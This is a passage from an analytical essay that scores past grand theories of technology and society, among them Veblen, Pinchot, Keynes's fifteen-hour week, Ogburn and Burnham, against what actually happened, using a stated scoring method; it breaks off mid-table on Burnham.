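# How well grand theories of technology and society predicted what happened

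## How to score a theory of social change

A grand theory of technology and society is a general account of how technology changes society as a whole that its author or readers used to make predictions. Twentieth-century writers built many such theories on electricity, aircraft, the atomic bomb, automation and the computer, and they usually had a definite idea of what each technology would do to work, property and government. Most of the dates they had in mind have passed, so anyone can check how often they were right, and about which things.

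How well past theories predicted events matters now because people are hearing similar theories about AI. In 2025 Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published an essay titled "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejected its claim that nobody can steer the technology. That October, US senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture called "AI could wipe out the working class". Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* examines the lecture as a possible case of a very old habit of thought. It is too early to check either account, but the record shows how earlier accounts of this kind turned out.

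### Technology as a cause

Technological determinism is the view that technology is the main cause of social change and fixes its direction. *Technological or Media Determinism* (Chandler, 1995) tentatively traces the term to the American economist Thorstein Veblen. It separates an extreme form, in which technology determines the entire shape of a society, from a milder one, in which technology shapes a wide range of social and cultural life. The line people quote most often for this view comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner used it as the epigraph to *Do Machines Make History?*

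Many scholars reject the view, and Chandler notes that sociologists often use "deterministic" as a term of abuse. The historian Lynn White Jr. gave the classic reply, that a device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". In *Technology and History*, Kranzberg (1986) called this too easy, because an open door is an invitation and whoever walks through it has to follow the corridor on the other side. But he also insisted that the same technology can have quite different results in different places. Rich countries banned the insecticide DDT after they saw that it harmed wildlife, because they could afford substitutes. India had used DDT to cut malaria from 100 million cases a year to about 15,000, and it kept using it.

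The DDT case implies that a good fit in one country is not enough to confirm a determinist theory. A determinist who says that a machine brings a certain kind of society with it is making a prediction about every country that adopts the machine. Many grand theorists were not determinists in this sense and left room for politics or choice, but their predictions can still be right or wrong.

These theories are interesting for their structural claims, which predict how people will arrange work, classes, families, firms or states rather than what devices will exist. The sociologist Daniel Bell collected forecasts of the time in his introduction to *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. One of them predicted a device. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a women's club that by 2000 housewives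 would probably have a box-shaped robot maid with one large eye and several arms. The big change in American homes by 2000 was structural: most married women had paid jobs.

### Six kinds of claim

A theory usually mixes several kinds of prediction, and they need separate scores. For example, a writer in 1950 who believed that cheap helicopters would remake American life might have made all six claims below.

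| Kind of claim | What it predicts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a technology will be able to do | By 1975 a family helicopter will fly itself from door to door. |
| Trend | That a measurable social quantity will rise, fall or reach a stated level | By 1975 more Americans will live in suburbs than in central cities. |
| Mechanism | How a technology acts on a social arrangement | Helicopters will empty the cities by making a fifty-mile trip to work as easy as a five-mile one. |
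| Power | Which group will gain or lose control | Mayors will lose their say over land use to a national air authority. |
| Event | That a particular event will happen | A large American city will vote to dissolve itself before 1970. |
| End-state | That society as a whole will settle into a new order | The age of cities will give way to a lasting civilisation of scattered villages. |

Capability claims are not structural. Most trend, mechanism, power and end-state claims are, and an event claim may or may not be.

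The invented writer would have got the trend right. Americans did move outward, and by the 1970 census the suburbs held more people than the central cities. But they went by car, so the writer would have been wrong about the mechanism, and about nearly everything else. An admirer could accurately quote the sentence about suburbs and call the writer a prophet, while a critic could just as accurately quote the one about self-flying helicopters, so we need to split a theory into separate claims before judging it.

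### The procedure

The scorer chooses up to three claims from each theory, the ones that its author or readers relied on most. The limit matters because a long book contains hundreds of sentences about the future, and a scorer who can pick freely among them can make almost any author look wise or foolish. Each claim also needs a date by which it should hold. Some authors named a year, but others wrote as if the change were imminent, so the scorer has to use judgement to infer a date.

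There are four possible verdicts: right, partly right, wrong, and too vague to decide.

The verdict needs a comparison with a simple baseline, meaning the prediction that things will stay as they are or that the current trend will continue. American suburbs were already growing faster than the cities in 1950, so extending the trend in the census tables could have matched the helicopter theorist's one success. Sometimes a theory does beat the baseline. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two professional futurists writing in Daedalus, calculated that the existing trend would give the world 7.2 billion people in 2000. Their own estimate, which allowed for what they believed about the causes of population growth, was 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

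The last step is to list omissions, the large social changes of the period that the theory did not predict. A theory can miss the largest change of its time even if all its predictions are right. Kahn and Wiener illustrated this by reconstructing what a sensible observer would have expected in 1900. They wrote that Britain and France were already clearly losing power relative to Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan. Anyone who predicted that this would continue would have scored "right" on most counts, but would have given no warning of the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of communism and fascism, or the Great Depression.

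Kahn and Wiener's "surprise-free" list for the last third of the twentieth century is a second example. It named East Germany among several countries that might become new intermediate powers, but East Germany ceased to exist in 1990. Kahn and Wiener had said, though, that thirty-three years without big political surprises would itself be very surprising.

Any theory leaves out nearly everything, so the list of omissions counted against it has to stay short. The list should include only changes that the theory ought to have had room for. For a theory of society as a whole, these include a world war or the movement of married women into paid work. A change in religious practice should not count against a book about factory automation.

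### Which theories, and who decides

The twenty theories in this comparison were all influential in their day, make claims that can be checked, and have deadlines that have passed or nearly passed. Each of these conditions biases the result. Bold, simple theories are more likely to become influential than cautious, heavily qualified ones, and they are probably less accurate. People also remember forecasts that came true or failed spectacularly and forget the rest, which could bias the result in either direction. Requiring checkable claims leaves out the vaguest theorists, so their vagueness isn't counted against them. The deadline requirement leaves out theorists who wrote about the very long run and may yet turn out to be right. The share of correct claims among these twenty is therefore not a base rate (the share of comparable past claims that came true) for grand theories in general.

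The verdicts are also judgements, and no outside body has certified them. Informed people will disagree with some of them, especially over whether a claim was "partly right" or "wrong". Each verdict comes with the claim, the date and the evidence, so that readers can change it and redo the count.

### Vague, self-defeating and rewritten predictions

The philosopher of science Karl Popper noticed the problem of vagueness early. *An Examination of Sir Karl Popper's Political Philosophy* (1976) recounts how he saw followers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler find confirmation wherever they looked. "The world was full of verifications", as he put it. Einstein's attitude struck him as the opposite. Verikukis (2007) quotes Popper's later recollection that Einstein was looking for crucial experiments and had said in advance that a result against him would make his theory untenable.

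That suggests testing a social theory by asking what an observer could have seen, by the deadline, that would have counted against the claim. For "more Americans will live in suburbs than in central cities", a census table could have shown the opposite. No observation could have contradicted "the helicopter will transform the meaning of distance", so the proper verdict is "too vague to decide", and the forecaster should get no credit for the prediction.

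Another problem is that people react to predictions. *Large predictions in history* uses rising seas as an example. Even if scientists can foresee that coastal cities will flood, societies may retreat, build water defences or try to engineer the atmosphere, and each response leads to a different society. People's reactions can prevent what was predicted, or bring it about if they start behaving as though the prediction were true.

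The economist Herbert Simon showed that a forecaster can, in principle, correct for the effect. Suppose a candidate would win 54 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Suppose also that for every point above 50 in the published forecast, a quarter of a point of the vote goes over to the underdog. Publish 54, and the candidate gets 53, so the forecast is wrong. Write *p* for the published figure. The result will then be 54 − 0.25(*p* − 50), and the forecaster needs the value of *p* that equals its own result:

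*p* = 54 − 0.25(*p* − 50), which gives *p* = 53.2.

A forecaster who knows how strongly voters react to a published forecast can allow for that reaction, so that a candidate forecast to get 53.2 percent of the vote does get 53.2 percent. Forecasters often lack the data to do this, and nobody has comparable data for a book announcing the end of capitalism. If people heed an author's warning and prevent the predicted outcome, the prediction is still false unless the author said it depended on people not acting. It is fair to record that the warning may have worked, but only where there is evidence that people acted on it. Otherwise, anyone who wrongly predicted a disaster could claim to have prevented it.

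People also revise theories after the event, and Marx's is the best-known case. Chandler observes that readers often take Marx for a technological determinist on the strength of isolated quotations like the one about the mills, while his defenders deny that he was one. An article at Mises Wire, a libertarian site, mentions a related defence, that Marx meant to describe tendencies, which other forces might hold back, rather than what must happen. That may well be the correct reading of Marx, but it shouldn't affect the score if it appears only after the stricter reading has failed. The score should depend on what the author published before the outcome, and any version the author softened later should count as a new claim with a later date.

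### Popper's argument that nobody can predict history

Popper thought much of this kind of forecasting could not succeed. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his term for the belief that history develops by necessity, according to discoverable laws, towards a definite end. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay built around the preface to that book, outlines his argument. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history, and there can be no science that predicts how societies develop in the way physics predicts how planets move.

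Popper's argument depends on its middle step, that we cannot predict how knowledge will grow. His short defence of it was that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery. Popper accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had constructed one elsewhere. He published it in 1982, and it was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

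The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his other objections. Natural science mostly makes conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and society is none of these. Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere, a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that forecasters can never be sure they know all the conditions a trend depends on, so they can't say how long it will last.

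Popper's argument rules out less than it seems to. He wrote in the same preface that it leaves room for testing social theories, economic ones for example, by predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. It excludes predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge shapes it. The argument therefore matters a great deal for claims about the final form of industrial society, which depends heavily on future discoveries, and very little for claims about school enrolments in five years' time.

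Reviewing Popper's book in Partisan Review (1959), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that scientific knowledge changes history only when society accepts it, which happens when the knowledge fits what that society needs and can do. He thought those needs and capacities show up as observable tendencies that a forecaster can project. This is a good argument against anyone who treats discoveries as independent of society. But he did not answer Popper's warning that tendencies change, and he in effect conceded this by saying that predicting history is never more than projecting tendencies.

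H. G. Wells is a harder case for Popper's argument. In a 1914 novel, Wells described "atomic bombs" falling in a war of the 1950s. He had read a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who expected scientists to unlock the energy in uranium one day, and Wells combined this with his own low opinion of international politics. He did not know how to build a bomb, and on Popper's argument he could not have known, but he did not need that knowledge to foresee such a weapon. People can sometimes foresee roughly what a discovery will make possible before anyone makes it, and that may be enough for social prediction.

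Popper's argument is about what someone could have *known*, but a claim counts as "right" if it came true, even by luck. His reasoning still implies that end-state claims should do badly and that trend claims with near dates should do better, which we can check against the record.

### Iklé on whether social predictions can be evaluated

Fred Charles Iklé, a political scientist and strategist, began his 1967 *Daedalus* essay "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?" with the idea that a prediction can come true and still be useless. He argued that people mostly want guiding predictions, which describe the consequences of the choices in front of them. He therefore defined one set of predictions as better than another if following it leads to a future we like more than the one we would have had by following the other.

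He then criticized the definition himself, because it works only in hindsight and usually not even then. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between Ford and Chrysler *shares* can look up later which did better, but someone who chooses between a Ford and a Chrysler *car* this way will never find out how the other car would have run. Most social choices are like the choice of car. A tally of right and wrong claims therefore measures something narrower than usefulness. A false alarm may have led people to do something sensible, but it still counts as false.

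Iklé also suspected that many predictions were never meant to guide anyone. He wrote that from Monday to Saturday we predict the year 2000 because we want to shape it, and on Sunday because we would like to know where we are going. It makes no difference whether the real future resembles a Sunday prediction. A fair number of grand theories read like Sunday predictions, and that may be part of their appeal.

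Iklé's most original point is that a forecaster has to guess what the facts will mean to the people living with them, as well as get the facts right, and that someone can have one skill without the other. A meteorologist can say how comfortable a given temperature and humidity will feel in Paris but can't say what they will be on a particular day next July. A chemist can work out the boiling point of a compound that does not yet exist but have no idea how it will smell. Iklé thought committees on the social effects of technology did badly at both. Almost everyone in 1967 was predicting great exploits in outer space. Iklé wondered whether by 2000 the public would treat a new one like a new dam in Oklahoma, which got a paragraph in the back of the newspaper. If he was right, a forecaster could predict an event perfectly and still be wrong about whether it mattered, and checking only whether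 the event happened as predicted would not reveal the mistake.

The same essay suggests that forecasts will probably omit things because forecasters choose their topics from recent problems. Iklé thought the Great Depression made social predictions gloomier for about twenty years, longer than the Depression itself lasted. He also noticed that the agenda of the Commission on the Year 2000, for which he was writing, was almost identical to President Johnson's legislative programme of the year before.

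Iklé reached no clear answer to his question, but he did not think social prediction was hopeless. He cited an April 1937 poll of the New York area in which 62 per cent of respondents expected another great European war to begin between 1939 and 1945, and 73 per cent expected that the United States would not stay neutral. A baseline forecast of no change would have missed both the war and the end of American neutrality.

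## Electricity, aircraft and shorter working hours, 1900 to 1946

Thorstein Veblen, Gifford Pinchot, John Maynard Keynes and William Ogburn tried to predict how machinery, electricity, economic growth and aircraft, respectively, would change whole societies over a generation or a century, whereas the New Yorkers who expected a war in 1937 were looking only a few years ahead. Of the four, only Keynes gave a date, so the deadlines for the others are inferred from what they wrote.

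### Veblen and the engineers

Chandler traces the term "technological determinism" to the economist Veblen, who published *The Engineers and the Price System* in 1921. Veblen argued that modern industry was a single interlocking machine that only technicians understood, yet investors who knew little about it decided how much it produced. If every factory ran at full capacity, prices would fall and so would profits, so owners kept some of their plant and workers idle. Veblen called this sabotage, a word people normally used about strikers. He repeated estimates that engineers with a free hand could produce three to twelve times as much.

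This was a claim about the economy of his own day, but it implies that output will stay far below capacity as long as owners run industry. The Depression supplied good evidence for the mechanism. The economist Gardiner Means found that between 1929 and 1933 American makers of farm machinery cut production by 80 per cent and prices by only 6 per cent. Farmers, who had no power over their market, produced nearly as much as before, and their prices fell by more than half.

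Veblen's numbers were much too high, though. Economists at the Brookings Institution estimated in 1934 that American industry had run at about 80 per cent of capacity in 1929, which leaves room for perhaps a quarter more output. National output rose by more than three-quarters between 1939 and 1944 under largely the same owners, once the government was buying. Veblen seems to have been partly right, but a lack of customers probably explained more of the idle plant than he allowed.

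Veblen claimed that engineers, rather than workers, could displace the owners, because a small group of technicians could halt industry by stopping work. American engineers never tried. A movement called Technocracy, led by Howard Scott, who had known Veblen in New York, drew heavy newspaper coverage in the winter of 1932–33 and then lost most of its following. The Soviet case is stronger evidence against Veblen, because he was describing what engineers could do, whether or not they chose to do it. The Soviet Union needed its engineers badly, yet Stalin's government put groups of them on trial in 1928 and 1930. In Czechoslovakia, an advanced industrial country, owners lost their factories in the 1940s to a state that the Communist Party came to control. Veblen's claim was wrong, although later theorists of the information society revived the idea of rule by technical experts.

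Veblen ended the book by assuring the owners that they had nothing to fear "just yet", though readers often remember him as predicting a revolution of engineers. He was writing during a panic about revolution, when federal agents were arresting thousands of suspected radicals. He was right, but anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have been right too. His main omission was the state, which by 1945 had become the biggest customer of American industry and strongly influenced what it made.

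### Pinchot and Giant Power

A steam engine drove a factory's machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to be close to the engine and the workers had to live near the factory. Many reformers of the 1920s blamed this arrangement for the crowded industrial city and expected electricity, which can travel along a wire, to undo it. Governor Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania put the idea to the state's General Assembly in 1925. According to *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* in Invention & Technology, his Giant Power plan called for huge power stations beside the western coal mines, high-voltage lines to the industrial east, and branch lines to small towns and farms along the way. Opponents kept the plan from being built.

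Pinchot's first prediction was that electric service would enter the life of every American "from the cradle to the grave". In 1925 about half of American homes had electricity, and by 1956 nearly 99 per cent did. For the towns, extending the trend would have given the same answer, since the share of all homes with power had risen from 35 to 53 per cent in the five years before he spoke. His prediction did better than the trend on farms. Private utilities saw little profit in them, and almost nine farms in ten still had no electric service in 1935, when the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration. Its first head was Morris Cooke, who had directed Pinchot's Giant Power survey, so Pinchot's own circle helped to make the prediction come true.

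He also predicted that electricity would scatter industry and shrink the slums. Henry Ford was already trying to scatter industry along the Rouge River in Michigan, where he turned old mills into small factories with their own water power. Seventeen men made screws and carburettor parts at one, and 350 made engine valves at another. Ford let the workers off at planting and harvest time so that they could farm. He thought 500 or 1,000 workers were enough for any factory, though his own River Rouge plant would eventually employ about 100,000. Ford said the village factories had lower costs, but Invention & Technology judges that they would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects.

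Meanwhile electricity was making big cities easier to build and live in. It ran the lifts in tall buildings and the underground trains that brought in workers, and long-distance lines carried power from remote areas into growing cities. Philadelphia and Pittsburgh both recorded their largest populations in the 1950 census, a generation after Pinchot's speech. Factories moved out of American cities in large numbers after 1950. Electric motors helped, because they let manufacturers spread their machines over a single floor on cheap land, but lorries and motorways probably mattered more. Pinchot was wrong as of 1950, though a reader who gives him until 1970 could score him "partly right".

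Pinchot could answer that he had asked for laws to go with the technology and never got them. But other places had public control. Ontario had a publicly owned power system before the First World War, and Toronto kept growing. Britain began a national grid in 1926, which freed light industry from the coalfields, and much of that industry moved to the edge of London.

Invention & Technology blames the visionaries' technological determinism, arguing that they expected society to adapt to the machine when people with money in cities and large factories were adapting the machine to their own ends. The point about people with money is convincing, but the determinist label fits Pinchot badly, since he wanted legislation because he thought the result depended on who controlled the power lines. Perhaps his mistake was simply to consider what electricity would make possible in a village but not in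 Philadelphia. He also left out the car, which dispersed Americans far more than the power line did.

Pinchot's third claim was that an "evil spider", a private monopoly over the nation's electricity, would form unless governments prevented it. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the privately owned electricity business, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up such companies. Because Pinchot had stated his condition in advance, it is fair to say in his defence that people acted on the danger. The verdict is "partly right", because control was split among eight companies, mergers were already under way in 1925, and nobody can know how far they would have gone without the law.

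### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" in 1930, as the Depression was setting in. He thought the slump would pass and that "science and compound interest" would go on making people richer. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy people's need for something to do.

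*The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares both of Keynes's numbers with what happened in Britain. Real income per head in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, which was already within his range of four to eight times, nineteen years before the forecast date. A fourfold rise over a century requires growth of 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise requires 2.1 per cent. British income per head had grown by only about 1 per cent a year in the decades before 1914, which would have produced a rise of 2.7 times over a century. Keynes's forecast was therefore much more accurate than one based on the earlier trend. He had assumed no important wars or population growth, but his forecast was right even though both happened.

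The fifteen-hour week needs more care, because the answer changes with the measure. Keynes was plainly thinking of men's jobs, so Crafts uses figures for men. He allows eight hours a day for sleep, which leaves 112 waking hours a week. In 1931 men worked an average of 2,500 hours a year:

2,500 ÷ 52 = 48.1 hours of paid work a week, leaving 112 − 48.1 = 63.9 hours.

With a fifteen-hour week they would have had 97 hours left:

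(97 − 63.9) ÷ 63.9 = a rise of 51.8 per cent.

By 2011 men worked 1,840 hours a year, or 35.4 a week, which left 76.6:

(76.6 − 63.9) ÷ 63.9 = a rise of 19.9 per cent.

Keynes was badly wrong on this measure. His forecast missed the 2011 figure by 20 hours, while a forecast that the 48-hour week would never change would have missed it by 13.

But a week in a man's working life leaves out the years after he stops. Crafts therefore adds up all the waking hours that a man of 20 could expect to spend outside paid work for the rest of his life. There are 5,844 waking hours in a year. Write *e* for the years he can expect to live, *r* for the years of retirement among them, and *h* for the hours he works in a year. The total is then

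5,844 × *e* − (*e* − *r*) × *h*.

Crafts estimates *r* by multiplying the chance that the young man will retire at each age from 50 to 89 by the remaining life expectancy at that age, then adding the results. He uses the death and retirement rates for the year he is estimating. In 1931 *e* was 47.1 years and *r* was 4.66 years. By 2011 they had risen to 59.4 and 16.37.

1931: 5,844 × 47.1 − 42.44 × 2,500 = 169,152 hours.

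2011: 5,844 × 59.4 − 43.03 × 1,840 = 267,959 hours.

That is a rise of 58.4 per cent. Men still worked for about 43 years, almost exactly as long as before, and spent nearly all their added years of life in retirement.

To compare this with Keynes, Crafts has to guess what Keynes would have predicted for a whole lifetime. He assumes a fifteen-hour week, universal retirement at 65 and, as demographers expected in the 1930s, no improvement in death rates above the age of 70. These assumptions give a rise of 53.0 per cent, which is less than the actual rise, so Crafts concludes that the outcome exceeded anything Keynes might have predicted.

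The conclusion depends heavily on that guess about death rates. Men gained 98,807 hours of free time, about 71,900 from living 12.3 years longer and only about 26,900 from doing less paid work. If Keynes had known men's life expectancy and retirement age in 2011, but had still expected a fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, the same formula would have given a rise of 85 per cent, well above the actual 58.

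Free time in these sums also includes housework and other unpaid work. Crafts separates leisure from unpaid work, although he guesses from American data that men did half as much housework in 1931 as in 1971. His central estimate is that lifetime leisure rose by 42.4 per cent, and other plausible guesses give 37 to 48 per cent. Keynes's assumptions imply a rise of 56.5 per cent.

| Measure, for British men | 1931 | 2011 | Change | Change implied by Keynes |
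|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly waking hours outside paid work, before retirement | 63.9 | 76.6 | +19.9% | +51.8% |
| Lifetime waking hours outside paid work, from age 20 | 169,152 | 267,959 | +58.4% | +53.0% |
| Lifetime leisure, without housework | 156,969 | 223,463 | +42.4% | +56.5% |
| Share of waking life in paid work | 38.5% | 22.8% | −15.7 points | −26.5 points |

The verdict on Keynes's fifteen-hour week is "wrong". The deadline is just over three years away, and average hours would have to fall by more than half to meet it. Ninety years after Keynes, someone else restated the prediction in terms of working hours over a lifetime, but that is a new claim and doesn't change the verdict on his. Readers who think Keynes's real subject was how much of life people would have to themselves can reasonably choose "partly right".

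Two omissions explain most of the gap between the measures: longer retirement, and married women's paid work, which drew men into housework their wives had done. About 10 per cent of married women in Britain had jobs in 1931, and 49 per cent did in 1971. Few people in 1930 would have foreseen either change. Experts did not expect life expectancy in old age to rise further, and many people saw a wife's job as an unfortunate result of poverty that should disappear as wealth grew. Even so, an essay on the future of work could have considered both.

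Crafts summarises several reasons economists have offered for why people who were five times richer did not work much less. A higher wage lets people afford more free time, but it also makes each free hour cost more in lost pay, and Keynes may have underrated the second effect. New goods created new wants, and advertising may have changed what people cared about. Some spending is also an attempt to keep up with the neighbours, which no amount of growth can satisfy.

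Crafts adds his own reason, that people have to pay for retirement. A man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so by 2011 he needed about 1.6 times the savings to maintain the same standard of living. In Crafts's example, a man whose pension is two-thirds of his final salary goes half-time at 55. He loses half his pay for ten years and then a third of a full salary in every year of retirement. This costs him 8.76 years' pay at 1931 life expectancy and 11.04 at 2011 life expectancy.

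It is hard to say how much each reason contributed, but one piece of evidence favours the first. In 1974 highly educated British men did 320 minutes of paid work a day, compared with 356 for men with little education. By 2014 the highly educated did more, 332 minutes compared with 318. If people stopped working once they had enough money, the better paid should have cut their hours first.

Keynes's third claim, a moral one, was that once people no longer needed to accumulate wealth, they would come to see the love of money as a kind of illness. The evidence so far points the other way, at least in the United States. In a long-running survey of first-year students, the share who thought it very important to be very well off rose from under half in the late 1960s to over four-fifths by the mid-2010s. But Keynes said the change would have to wait "at least another hundred years", so the claim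 is too vague to decide, because no observation in 2030 could count against him.

### Ogburn, cultural lag and the family plane

William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, had a more systematic method than the other three. It began with cultural lag, an idea he set out in 1922. He argued that inventions change material life quickly, while laws, customs and institutions adapt later, and that people suffer from the mismatch in the meantime. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machines injured American workers for decades before the states passed laws to compensate them.

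Ogburn's idea of cultural lag often describes events well, but he himself saw a weakness in using it to predict them. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), Ogburn could not measure the lags, because adjustment is a matter of degree and often happens gradually. Without knowing how long a lag should last, nobody can show that it failed to close on time.

Ogburn's method of tracing effects is easier to check. In his account, an invention first changes the habits of the people who make and use it, and those habits then affect businesses, then families and governments, and finally beliefs. He compared the process to one billiard ball striking another until the force is spent. The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan recalled in the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* that Ogburn liked to speculate about a link between the tin can and the falling birth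 rate.

Ogburn knew that an invention has less influence on later changes in a chain than on the first. He reasoned that if an invention is one of four influences on a first change, and that change is one of six influences on a second, the invention accounts for one-tenth of the second change. He seems to have added four and six. Multiplying a quarter by a sixth gives one twenty-fourth, so an invention's influence on later changes may be even weaker than he calculated.

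He still thought forecasting was possible, for two reasons that Godin describes. First, an invention takes about 25 years to come into wide use, which gives forecasters time to study it. Second, several inventions often contribute to the same effect, and forecasters can be more confident about an effect when it has many causes.

In 1946 Ogburn applied these ideas in *The Social Effects of Aviation*, written with Jean Adams and S. C. Gilfillan. The book predicted, among other things, that aviation would slightly reduce births because some families would choose to buy and run a plane rather than have another child. This depended on enough families owning planes to affect the number of births.

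Personal planes did not become a common household purchase. American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* reports that Americans bought 33,254 of them in 1946, when Macy's in New York sold them on the same floor as household appliances. Sales halved in 1947 and halved again in 1948, although the appliances continued to sell well. In the early 1980s the country still had fewer than 100,000 personal aircraft.

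Ogburn was no worse than his contemporaries, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* praises him as a voice of restraint who listened to ordinary people rather than promoters. Other forecasts were too optimistic. In 1945 a *Saturday Evening Post* study forecast between three and fifteen million personal planes after the war, and even the more cautious Civil Aeronautics Administration expected at least 400,000 within a decade. But ordinary people were a poor guide too, as 39 per cent of a women's magazine's readers said in one wartime survey that they planned to take flying lessons. Some writers did better by considering cost. One wartime book on the future of aviation, as summarised by Kirkus Reviews, predicted that few people would be able to afford even the cheaper personal planes.

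Ogburn's claim that aircraft would slightly reduce births fails because hardly any families bought the planes. The average number of children per American woman rose from a little over two in the mid-1930s to about 3.7 in 1957, but this does not refute the claim by itself, since births could have risen for other reasons even if aircraft had reduced them slightly.

The case is instructive because the prediction passed Ogburn's own tests. American births had been falling for more than a century, he believed that trends rarely change direction suddenly, and many influences besides aircraft seemed to be pushing births down. The baby boom was the book's most serious omission, since population was one of its subjects.

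The third claim, which underlies Ogburn's method, is that inventions spread slowly enough to leave time to foresee their effects. The verdict is "partly right". Ogburn was right that inventions spread slowly. The jet engine and the helicopter both existed in 1946, but jet airliners did not begin regular Atlantic service until 1958. However, he could not tell who would buy the machines just from knowing about them. George Wise, who later counted American predictions from 1890 to 1940, also found that forecasters were worse at predicting effects than inventions.

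Ogburn sometimes handled this problem well. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reprints a paragraph from a 1947 article in which he considered a machine that would print a newspaper at home from a radio signal. He doubted that it would sell widely, because a paper that came by post was cheaper and farmers could already hear the news on the radio. If he had asked the same question about the family plane, he would have compared it with the family car. He also did well with a simple trend. Duncan reports that he expected average American family income to double between 1950 and the end of the century, and it more than doubled.

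### Claims and verdicts

| Claim, with the date used for scoring | Kind | Simple baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veblen: while owners run industry, output stays far below capacity (1940) | Mechanism | Some plant stays idle, as in 1921 | Partly right |
| Veblen: engineers are the group able to displace the owners (1950) | Power | Owners keep control | Wrong |
| Veblen: no such takeover is near (1940) | Event | Owners keep control | Right, like the baseline |
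| Pinchot: electricity reaches every home (1955) | Trend | Rapid spread in towns, very slow spread on farms | Right |
| Pinchot: electricity disperses industry and shrinks slums (1950) | Mechanism | Big cities keep growing | Wrong |
| Pinchot: without public control, electricity becomes a private monopoly (1935) | Power | Mergers continue | Partly right |
| Keynes: living standards rise four to eight times (2030) | Trend | Growth of 1 per cent a year, a rise of 2.7 times | Right, on figures to 2011 |
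| Keynes: a fifteen-hour working week (2030) | Trend | The week stays at 48 hours | Wrong |
| Keynes: the love of money fades (no earlier than 2030) | End-state | Attitudes stay as they are | Too vague to decide |
| Ogburn: enough families own planes to affect household choices (1970) | Trend | Private flying stays rare | Wrong |
| Ogburn: buying planes slightly lowers births (1970) | Mechanism | Planes have no effect on births | Wrong |
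| Ogburn: slow adoption leaves time to foresee an invention's effects (1970) | Mechanism | People go on using aircraft as they did in 1946 | Partly right |

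## Rule by managers, the end of capitalism and the atomic bomb, 1940 to 1955

Veblen believed engineers could take industry away from its owners. Twenty years later, James Burnham argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers were already doing so in every advanced country. The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected capitalism to give way to socialism. After the war, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the atomic bomb to end either civilisation or the independence of states.

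### Burnham's case for the managers

Burnham taught philosophy at New York University and was also a leader of the American Trotskyists, communists who sided with Leon Trotsky against Stalin. Le Blanc reports in *From Revolutionary Intellectual to Conservative Master-Thinker* that Burnham sometimes came to their committee meetings in a tuxedo. He left the movement in 1940 but kept its assumption that whoever controls production rules society.

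Most people who expected capitalism to end assumed that socialism would replace it. In *The Theory of the Managerial Revolution* (1941), a condensed version of the book for Partisan Review, Burnham started his argument by pointing out that "capitalism will continue" and "socialism will replace it" can't both be true but can easily both be false.

Burnham thought capitalism was finished because it could no longer employ its workers, use its savings or develop poor countries at a profit. He didn't expect socialism to replace it either. Russia had abolished private ownership of industry without becoming equal or free. By his figures, which Le Blanc repeats, the top 11 or 12 per cent of the Soviet population received about half the national income, while the top tenth of Americans received 35 per cent. Workers also controlled no industry, whereas merchants and manufacturers under feudalism had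 spent centuries gaining control of the economy before they took over the state.

Managers did control industry. Byrne's biographical chapter *The New Elite* (2025) explains that Burnham relied for this point on *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, a 1932 study in which Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed that the people running many large companies owned few of the shares. Burnham thought the owners had retreated from production into finance, and then from finance into idleness. He expected the state to own the factories, managers to control the state, and power to pass from parliaments to boards and bureaus. He saw Stalin's Russia, Nazi Germany and Roosevelt's New Deal as different stages of the same change.

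He based his new map of the world on where industry was located. Tariffs, currencies and borders were strangling the European economy, so he expected small sovereign states to disappear. Advanced industry existed in only three areas: the United States, north-central Europe, and Japan with eastern China. Each would become the core of a "super-state". None would be strong enough to conquer the others, so they would fight over the rest of the world.

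Burnham dated the start of the change to the First World War and expected it to be complete about fifty years later, "perhaps sooner", so 1968 is a fair date for scoring his prediction.

### Orwell checks the predictions

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), George Orwell listed four predictions from *The Managerial Revolution* and the writings around it: Germany would win the war, Germany and Japan would survive as great powers, Germany would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain, and the Soviet Union would be defeated. He added two more from Burnham's later articles. Orwell linked several of these predictions to the war news of the time, and the rest also followed the news.

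| What Burnham predicted | When he wrote | What was happening | What followed |
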